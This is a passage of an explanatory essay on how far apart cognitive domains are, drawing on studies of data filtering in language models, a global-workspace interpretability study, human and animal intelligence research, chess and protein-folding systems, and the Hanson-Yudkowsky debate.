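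The gap between filtered and ordinary models widens as models get larger. This seems to count against the idea that larger models rely more on one general ability, which might be expected to help them work out more of a missing subject for themselves. But the evidence comes mainly from how well models predict specialised text, which is full of names, dates and measurements that reasoning cannot supply, such as the year in which someone first described a virus. A larger ordinary model memorises more of these details, which widens the gap whether or not the filtered model reasons better.

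### Facts and skills

Facts are probably the easiest part of a domain to remove. Most facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge like this but not for general tendencies, such as producing insulting text, which require no specific knowledge. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes less robust than models trained on unfiltered text.

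Their own models also kept the reading and reasoning skills that people apply to biological facts. They could read an unfamiliar passage on the subject and answer questions about it. By Arbital's definition, these skills and the missing facts belong to separate domains.

None of these studies tried to remove a skill such as planning, and it is hard to see how a filter could. Recipes, detective novels, legal arguments and computer programs all contain plans, usually without using the word. A filter that discarded all of them would leave little text for learning anything else. Confining planning to one part of the network would run into the same problem, because researchers would first have to label the text that involves planning.

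Models also seem to use planning for tasks that don't look like planning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night". Before writing the second line, the model already represented the word "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced this representation with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so it depended on a rhyme the model had not yet written.

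A language model that could not plan might therefore also write worse verse, and perhaps worse prose. If so, planning is an ability that many domains rely on, and removing it would make planning look close to all of them.

### A shared workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues went beyond rhymes and asked whether language models contain anything similar to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialised processes in the brain work separately but can all read a small amount of information in a shared space.

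For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction of change in the model's internal state that would make that word more likely, either immediately or later, on average over 1,000 texts. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the J-space. In the model's middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in its internal activity.

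The researchers then tested whether different tasks use the same representation. In prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, they swapped the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered every question as if it were about China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times (40%), and 101 times (53%) at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may represent differently.

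To test which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers suppressed its ten most active directions at each point in the text and gave the model 14 tasks. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review is positive, or finding an answer in a passage. They fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and questions that require two steps of reasoning. Arithmetic scores fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

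This is a single dissociation, and difficulty might explain it. Writing a sonnet is harder than recognising a positive review, so almost any damage might affect the sonnet first. Another experiment addresses this objection. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. Naming a language is surely no harder than writing in it, so difficulty can't explain why the replacement changed the naming but not the writing.

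The evidence comes from the company that makes the models, though outsiders had some influence on the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study changed while they were discussing it with one of its researchers, partly because of their questions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only single-token concepts, and that they have not shown that the rest of the network consists of separate modules.

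### Why shared parts do not establish a general capacity

The fact that many tasks use the J-space or the multiple-demand network doesn't show that either is the seat of general intelligence, because a shared part may only carry information. Damage to such a part would impair many abilities, but improving it wouldn't supply the knowledge each ability requires. For example, when the model reads "China" in place of "France", it can give the right capital and main language only if it has separately learned that they are Beijing and Chinese. A model that had never learned any capitals would fail however well its workspace functioned.

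A part can also be necessary for many tasks without limiting how well a mind does them. Suppose a model's score in any subject is the lower of two numbers, one for a shared part and one for its knowledge of the subject. If the shared part is 80, knowledge of law is 50 and knowledge of chemistry is 30, the model scores 50 in law and 30 in chemistry. Damage that reduces the shared part to 20 lowers both scores to 20, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability, but raising the shared part from 80 to 100 improves neither score. This is one reason why damaging a mind can reveal a strong connection between two domains even when training in one hardly improves the other.

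General intelligence also includes the ability to learn, but nearly all these experiments test skills the person or model already has. A more relevant experiment would teach an unfamiliar subject to two identical copies of a model, one with its J-space intact and one with it suppressed, and compare how much training each needed. If the suppressed copy learned facts as quickly as the other but took far longer to learn new methods, the shared part would have a role in learning.

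A learner that can master many subjects may well store each one in a different place, so finding separate parts isn't evidence against a general capacity. In Roland and colleagues' network, one training procedure trained both the virology module and the Lisp module. Switching off either module shows where the network stores that subject, but not how many other subjects the same procedure could have taught it.

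## Why humans outperform other apes in so many domains

People have learned sailing, algebra, law and surgery with brains that all work in much the same way. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third of the size, have learned none of these. Yudkowsky regards this contrast as the main evidence for general intelligence, and his argument has three steps:

1. Humans learn and perform far better than chimpanzees in a great many domains at once.
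2. Evolution did not prepare humans for most of these domains, because none of our ancestors needed to prove theorems or land probes on Mars.
3. Separate instincts therefore can't explain the human advantage, so the domains must share underlying problems that human brains solve better.

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam reinforced with a honeycomb. Yudkowsky accepts that people find walking much easier to learn than calculus, so his argument doesn't require humans to be equally good at everything. It also doesn't require a single mechanism, because the human advantage could come from an unknown number of new ways of processing information, improvements to old ones, and added resources such as larger brains. His conclusion is therefore compatible with both Spearman's single factor and Thomson's many small elements.

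### Ships, anvils and hidden similarities

Yudkowsky uses the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain to show how tasks can have hidden similarities. To the Greek, a ship's captain and a smith seem to do completely different work, and learning to fight with a spear doesn't teach anyone to use a sword and shield. But a modern observer might notice that all four activities involve building long plans out of smaller routines, perhaps a job of the cerebral cortex, and correcting movements as they happen, perhaps a job of the cerebellum. If human brains do both jobs better than chimpanzee brains, humans will be better at all four activities. Yudkowsky calls this example hugely oversimplified.

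He infers that people intuitively underestimate how much tasks have in common. The differences between a ship and an anvil are obvious, but recognizing the shared mental work requires a theory of it. Learning about the brain has already made some tasks look more alike, and he expects further discoveries to do the same. Someone who expects to move from 50% to 70% confidence tomorrow should already be at 70% today, so he thinks people should assume more similarity now than they can yet explain.

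However, people can also intuitively overestimate how much tasks have in common. Few would have expected that S.F.'s practice with digits would not help him remember letters, or that people with aphasia could do algebra. Future discoveries could therefore reveal more separations between domains as well as more similarities.

### Why the argument does not rest on g

Yudkowsky compares the study of g to measuring how well individual pigeons fly. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, not whether one factor explains why some pigeons fly faster and turn more tightly than others. Similarly, studying differences among people explains little about what nearly all people have and chimpanzees lack. He accepts that g is some evidence for general intelligence, as is the mathematician John von Neumann's success in several disciplines, but he considers the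 comparison with chimpanzees much stronger evidence.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees provides weak statistical evidence, because with only two species, any two traits in which humans are ahead correlate perfectly. Humans land probes on Mars, prove Fermat's Last Theorem and cook their food, and chimpanzees do none of these, so the comparison alone can't show that rocketry has more in common with number theory than with cooking. The argument depends on the claim that evolution prepared humans for neither rocketry nor number theory.

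This claim is hard to dispute for number theory, but weaker for persuasion or toolmaking, which our ancestors probably needed. Evolution could also have improved several separate abilities that people later combined in new ways. Yudkowsky himself points out that programmers have to adapt brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing. Ten separate abilities allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, so a few adaptations could serve many new domains. Humans would then outperform other apes in all of them, even though two domains that used different abilities might have nothing in common.

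### Children and apes on the same tests

Comparing adults also confuses what human brains can do with what people have learned from their societies. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reduced this problem by testing children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. The study gave 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans the same 16 tasks, which none of them had seen before.

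The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The researchers reasoned that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should lead by about the same amount on both kinds of task. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

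| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living and exchanging knowledge in cultural groups.

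About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from social learning, which was measured with only three trials. Without it, the gap falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large. Children and chimpanzees had equal physical scores overall but differed on individual tasks. Children were better at using noise to find a hidden reward (85% against 61%), while many more chimpanzees managed to use the stick (74% against 23%). Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would be useful in many domains outside social life.

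The results are evidence against a uniform human advantage at this age, but Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about learning. The tasks measured what the children and apes could do almost immediately, not how much they could learn in a year. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the children equalled animals four times their age on the physical tasks. A more direct test would be to teach young children and young apes an unfamiliar physical skill, without relying on demonstrations, and compare how much practice they needed.

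### Culture as a rival explanation

Michael Tomasello, who took part in the study, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich prominently defend the view that humans owe much of their range of abilities to learning from each other. On this view, people can build rockets because they inherit knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Seed and Tomasello (2010) likewise link uniquely human skills to a cultural way of life, and describe an understanding of objects and space that all primates share.

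A simple calculation shows how powerful this could be. Suppose that each generation of a species discovers 10 useful things and passes on a fraction r of everything the previous generation knew. Its stock of knowledge levels off at

10 / (1 − r).

If one species retains half of its knowledge each generation, its stock levels off at 20. If another retains 90%, its stock levels off at 100, five times as much, although its members are no better at discovering anything.

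If culture works like this, humans could be ahead in sailing and smithing just because novices can learn both from experts, even if the two domains had no other problem in common. This would explain why humans are ahead in so many domains that evolution did not prepare them for, but it would not show that those domains are close to each other.

Learning from others may itself be a general capacity. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, note that researchers increasingly attribute social learning to general mechanisms that also serve other kinds of learning. An apprentice who has watched a smith still has to practise, notice mistakes and correct them. A pupil who copies a proof without understanding it can't use the method on a new problem. Burkart and colleagues propose that the benefits of learning from others helped general intelligence to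 evolve.

Exposure to people is not enough for an animal to acquire human knowledge. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with humans, yet they hardly ever copied the demonstrated solutions. Sensitivity to people is not enough either. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which dogs did better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones, and dogs that live with people still learn very little of what people know. Humans must therefore bring something more to culture, but these experiments can't show how much of it is imitation, language or a broader ability to learn.

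### General factors in other animals

If other animals have some general intelligence, humans may have extended an existing capacity. Researchers look for general intelligence within a species by testing whether the same individuals do well on many different tasks, much as Spearman did with schoolboys. They also compare species to see whether some do better than others on all kinds of tasks.

The best evidence within species comes from mice. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor generally accounts for 30–40% of the variance in rodents' scores. In a study of 241 mice, it accounted for 38% of the variance on a standard set of five learning tasks, equivalent to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.23. In another study, of 29 mice, working-memory training raised general performance, mainly by improving attention. Similar training in people has mostly failed to improve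 performance on tasks they hadn't practised.

Small samples make many of the other results hard to interpret. One study tested 16 New Zealand robins on six tasks and found a factor that accounted for 34% of the variance. With so few birds, the largest component would account for about a third of the variance on average even if the tasks were unrelated. The positive result is therefore weak evidence on its own.

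Results conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general intelligence factor. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2010, they found two factors in chimpanzees and three in children, but no general factor in either. Hopkins and colleagues did find one in 2014, when they tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 similar tasks. They estimated that genetic differences explained about 53% of its variation. Burkart and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to statistical choices, such as whether researchers assign tasks to domains before the analysis.

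*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities. The average was 0.185 (95% interval 0.087 to 0.287), which the paper describes as relatively weak support for general intelligence. At that average, one ability typically accounts for only about 3% of the variance in another (0.185² ≈ 0.03). But if six tests all correlated at 0.185, the first principal component would account for (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6 = 32% of their variance, so very weak correlations can produce a general factor that seems substantial.

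Newer studies have looked for a general factor in other species. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports such evidence from a new set of tests. Researchers disagree about cleaner fish. Aellen and colleagues found no general factor in them, and *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf, 2023) reanalysed the same data.

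Comparisons between species give stronger results. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task, in which a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. In another analysis, covering 62 primate species, one factor accounted for 65% of the variance in innovation, social learning, tool use, foraging for hidden food and deception. Both factors were correlated with brain size. But *A Modular Mind?* (Amici and colleagues, 2012), which used data from individual animals of seven primate species, did not find a general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual scores could have hidden one. Skills peculiar to each species could also have hidden it if the species were close in general ability.

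### What the animal factors mean

Burkart and colleagues consider it unlikely that a species with a larger brain does better on every test simply because it has more separate skills, since a specialised skill can take very little brain tissue. They also found that the general factor across primate species accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in self-control, which other researchers had measured independently. This suggests that the factor reflects something involved in controlling many kinds of behaviour, although the comparison covers only about 11 species.

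Several commentators on the article argue that a mental capacity can't be inferred from a statistical factor. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction that can't support conclusions about how cognition works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Buskell (2017), in *Domains of generality*, adds that Burkart and colleagues describe general intelligence in several ways that are not equivalent.

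The commentators are right that correlations alone can't establish a general capacity. Tasks may correlate because they all test the same narrow ability, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out for associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another). Burkart and colleagues recognise the need for independent tests and suggest training animals to solve a problem in one domain, then seeing whether those with higher general scores are better at applying the solution in another. In 2017 they knew of no such test in rodents or primates.

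If mice do have a general capacity, then some generality evolved long before humans. That still would not explain why people can learn so much more than mice can, including engineering.

### What the human case shows about AI

The human case shows that a physical system can learn a wide variety of domains, including many that played no part in its design. But it is only one case, and human brains evolved by small changes to the brains of earlier apes. Humans could not evolve an instinct for number theory, because no ancestor had a use for one. A developer, however, can train an AI system directly on number theory or build a program for a single task. A broad capacity to learn may therefore have been the only practical way for evolution to produce a species that could do mathematics, even if engineers can build a system that does mathematics in other ways.

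Human success across many domains is strong evidence for shared capacities because evolution did not prepare humans separately for each one. A language model's success in many subjects isn't directly comparable, because its developers may have trained it on all of them. A closer parallel would be a model that quickly learned a subject missing from its earlier training.

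## Specialist and general AI systems in practice

Predictions about AI often contain a guess about the distance between domains. For example, someone who expects that a machine will need general intelligence to win at chess is guessing that any practical design that could play championship chess would also come close to many other skills. Several of these predictions are now old enough to check.

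### Chess without poetry

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, a computer specialised for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

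Deep Blue lacked even some abilities that seem to be part of chess. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce excellent moves. People who play well can nearly always answer such questions, but in Deep Blue the ability to play chess was far from the ability to answer questions about it.

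Davis still defended part of Hofstadter's idea. He credited Kasparov's 1996 match win against Deep Blue to Kasparov's ability to step back from the game and find the program's weaknesses. He argued that a reasoner with this ability would remain far more adaptable than one without it, even if a later program won a match. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 is consistent with that view.

Chess programs of this kind relied on knowledge that people had written into them, such as the value of each piece and the signs of a safe king. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced this knowledge with a learning method, AlphaZero. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will probably win. A search then uses these estimates to explore the most promising continuations. The program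 plays against itself and adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time to overtake an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | under 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

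AlphaZero's training times were short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated games at once. It searched more selectively than its rivals. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Silver and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and network design, and nearly all the same settings, for the three games, but trained a separate copy of the network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, so only the learning method was general, as with AlphaGo.

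The result is more impressive because the network's design suited Go better than chess or shogi. The rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and mostly concern neighbouring points, whereas a chess pawn moves only forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. But all three games have fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can play millions of games against itself without harming anyone. Lawyers and car designers have no comparable simulator, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence of how quickly a similar method could learn their work.

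### Language models and the specialists they replaced

In language, the trained model itself turned out to be general. Developers used to build or adapt a separate system for each task, such as translation or answering questions, but general language models then began to outperform these specialized systems.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly predicted the last word of a passage 86% of the time on LAMBADA, where the previous best system had scored 68%. But on another language task, judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49%, no better than guessing.

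These tasks share vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world, all of which help a model predict text. Web pages also contain translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so the model's training data included many examples of the tasks themselves. The specialists' domains may have been close together, but the training data also covered all of them.

Chess was in the training data too, yet language models have played it badly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 of them in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. A competition in August 2025 produced somewhat better results. Chessdom (2025) reports that the winner, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok, 1395. With a gap of 291 points, o3 should score

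1 / (1 + 10^(−291/400)) = 84%

of the available points against Grok. The two tests used different rules and opponents, so their results are not directly comparable, and neither included the models released in autumn 2026.

Hofstadter expected the best chess players to be general systems, but the most general systems of 2025 were much weaker at chess than the specialists. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model, because developers don't build language models to specialise in particular games. Lack of practice seems to be a large part of the problem, since an eight-billion-parameter model trained on chess came close to much larger reasoning models in ChessArena's tests.

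### AlphaFold and the case for specialists

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In a blind test reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

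AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds, because a change in one has to be compatible with a change in the other. A language model could be trained on every biology textbook without learning to infer these contacts from thousands of sequences.

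The two kinds of system share some components. AlphaFold's network and the transformers behind language models both use attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the input affect how the network processes the others. But their data, training objectives and forms of output are quite different. As with AlphaZero, engineers could reuse general components, but nearly all the knowledge was specific to the problem.

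AlphaFold is good evidence that a specialist system can solve a major scientific problem without being able to do anything else. Protein structure prediction also suited a specialist unusually well. The input and output always take the same form, biologists had spent decades building a public database of correct answers, and anyone can compare a prediction with a measured structure. Running a biology laboratory has none of these advantages.

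### Content or a few general methods

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and later material. Much of their disagreement depended on the distance between domains. If ability comes mainly from many separate pieces of knowledge, a system that has mastered law still has nearly everything to learn about medicine, but if ability comes from a few general methods, a system with those methods can master both quickly.

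Hanson took the first view. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically more productive than other teams and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) therefore predicts that future superintelligences will owe their broad abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

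Yudkowsky gave far more weight to architecture, the general design of a mind. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he argued that chimpanzees have skills people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but that they don't outdo people in any field of science by having more relevant knowledge. Hanson replied that humans owed their lead to culture, an explanation Tomasello and Henrich also defend.

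The first striking new evidence came from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as support for his side, because the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

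Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more, and expected that most jobs in the economy would still need complex combinations of tools. His reply is strong on the question of distance between domains, since AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. Its success showed that one general method could replace human knowledge in one domain, but not that mastering Go made other domains easier to learn.

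*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared both men's predictions with what had happened by the time of GPT-4. These are its main verdicts.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Yes | Only with difficulty | Hanson |
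| Will improvements in one AI project help others? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Can the right architecture do without most human knowledge? | No | Yes | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

The review judges Hanson's record slightly better than Yudkowsky's overall, but readers challenged some of its verdicts. One commenter objected that language models still have no practical way to share what they have learned except by training on each other's output. Another gave Hanson a clear win on the importance of computing power and large investments, and Yudkowsky an equally clear win on how general AI architectures would become.

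Some of the evidence supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. A better transformer would improve speech recognition, language and image systems alike, which the review counts in Hanson's favour because he had predicted that AI projects would share their advances. But this overlap also shows that very different domains can use one learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of the mind.

Yudkowsky later claimed that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued AI could be, and that Hanson would not have expected it to exist. The review found no clear prediction of this kind in the debate, but it did find Yudkowsky's estimate that about ten insights, or possibly only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level intelligence. In the review's assessment, progress seems to have come from a great many small improvements.

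Human knowledge remained important after AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large part of what people have written. But Hanson, in defending Cyc, assumed that people would have to enter much of the knowledge by hand, whereas language models learned it from text using one fairly simple method. Both men were partly right, because a few general methods can learn a wide range of subjects, but a system trained with them still needs an enormous amount of content to be good at those subjects.

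### Drexler's services

In a third forecast, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could get all the useful abilities of a superintelligence from a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would help develop new ones, so the collection could handle almost any task without any single agent needing general intelligence.

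On this view, the distance between domains matters less because a developer can build another service for a distant domain instead of extending an existing system to cover it. AlphaFold and chess engines fit the forecast well, as do products in which a language model passes calculations to a calculator or questions to a search engine.

Developers now build many of their services on the same general models. Suppose that a specialist costs $20 million to build from scratch, while a general model costs $500 million, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, specialists cost $20n million and the general model costs $(500 + n) million, so the general model is cheaper for 27 tasks or more. A company that needs a system for only one task should therefore build a specialist, while a company that sells to every industry should build the general model, even if each specialist would work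 slightly better.

Drexler's claim that specialised services would suffice could still be true despite the success of general models, since developers may have chosen general models only because they were cheaper. But that success makes his proposal less attractive in one respect. When a company adapts a general model to answer questions about tax, the model keeps most of its knowledge of chemistry and programming. The product is limited to one task, but the underlying model is still close to many others, like the blue-car driver with an added component that stops it from driving red cars.

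### Predictors, planners and engineers

People have also argued that an AI could be very good at predicting without being close to planning. Predicting what will happen seems to take fewer abilities than deciding what to do, so turning a predictor into an agent might require a lot more work.

AlphaZero suggests that the step from prediction to planning can be short. Its network only predicts good moves and the likely result, and a general search procedure turns these predictions into plans. This works because the predictions already cover the consequences of every available action and the rules specify exactly which position each move leads to. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the shape of a protein but has no information about laboratories, budgets or patients, so a developer who wanted it to plan a drug trial would have to add nearly everything.

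Language models start as predictors of text, and developers have turned them into agents with comparatively little further training, as Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues did in their office-task experiment. Pretraining had probably supplied much of what their model needed, since people write a great deal about their plans and how they turned out. A model that predicts human writing about everything is therefore probably much closer to planning than a narrow predictor, which can be far from it.

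Planning ability can be confined to one domain. AlphaGo planned extremely well at Go, but it could not have planned to wake its opponent with a phone call the night before the match. That would have required knowledge of phones, people and sleep, which it had no way to learn.

People also dispute whether a superhuman engineer could be ignorant of human psychology. AlphaFold shows that a system can solve a very hard technical problem without any knowledge of people, but predicting a protein's structure is only one part of an engineer's or biologist's work. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky accepted that a machine could beat people at chess in a narrow, inhuman way. He doubted that anyone could easily build a machine that matched human biology research but couldn't learn many other jobs, and compared such a machine to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

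AlphaFold does not refute him, because it doesn't choose which protein to study, design experiments or explain surprising results. Language models come closest to doing all these things, and they have learned a lot about people from their training data. An AI system that can do engineering without that knowledge may well be possible, but developers have not found it the easiest kind to build. To make one from a language model, they would have to filter psychology out of the training data, which would probably be as hard as filtering out planning.

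### The uneven profile of current models

General models are still much better at some things than others, and two strong models can rank in opposite orders on different tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 30.16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from experts in many subjects. One model did twice as well as another on ARC-AGI-3 but worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

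Test conditions can change scores greatly. The ARC Prize Foundation verified both ARC-AGI-3 scores, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Both exam scores come from *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), published by OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The 6.4-point lead might also change with different search tools.

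Even if the reversal is real, it is compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores. If scores on two benchmarks are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, this is about 21%, or one pair in five. Reversals should be even more common between models of similar overall strength, because small differences in particular skills are then enough to change the order.

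Comparisons of task length show larger differences between domains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

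This gap is easier to interpret as a delay. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or 21 months, and a factor of 100 takes 6.6, or about 27 months. Computer use would be about two years behind software. Horizons have grown a lot since METR made this comparison, so the gap may now be different. For many of the tasks, METR also had to estimate how long people take, and a science question that takes an expert an hour may demand very different abilities from an hour of programming.

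Physical skills are another weak point. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a model that already understood images and text to control a robot arm. In situations missing from the robot's training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without that background. The model could use knowledge from the web to choose the right object, but its physical skills were still limited to those in the robot data.

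This experiment is three years old and a poor guide to what robots can do now, but it is still useful evidence about distance because it separates two parts of the same task. Choosing which object to pick up was close to what the model had learned from text and images, while moving the arm was far from it. Web pages rarely record the forces and joint angles needed to pick something up, so developers have to collect that data from robots or simulate it.

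### Abilities that nobody trained for

If a model becomes good at something its developer never trained it to do, the new skill must be close to something it did learn. Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos Preview became good at finding security flaws is an important example. But "not trained for security" can mean several things:

- the developer did not set out to make the model good at security;
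- none of the tasks in its later training were about security;
- none of its training data contained information about security;
- none of its training tasks exercised the skills that security work requires.

The first two could easily be true while the others are false. If only 0.1% of a hypothetical training set of 20 trillion tokens were about security, that would still be 20 billion tokens, or roughly 150,000 books. Ordinary programming tasks also exercise relevant skills. A model that learns to fix a crash caused by reading the wrong part of a computer's memory has practised much of what it needs to find the same kind of flaw in someone else's program.

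Developers can check such a surprise by searching the training data, as an older case shows. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removed non-English web pages from the data for GPT-2. The model could still translate some French into English, though far less well than dedicated systems. When they searched the remaining data, they found about 10 megabytes of French out of 40 gigabytes, around 0.025%. The ability therefore had a source in the data, equivalent to perhaps 20 novels.

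Copying from human examples is easier to rule out for AlphaZero than for a model trained on much of the web, because AlphaZero received only the rules of the game. Silver and colleagues found that it discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings during training, and it could not have copied them from human games.

Outsiders can test whether a released model has an ability, but to establish where the ability came from, they need the training data and records of later training, which frontier developers rarely publish. Even complete data might not settle the matter, because a developer that trains several versions of a model and releases the one that does best on tests that include security has selected for security without training on it. Researchers can repeat the experiment on open models with public training data, but a small model may fail to develop a skill that a much larger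 one would.

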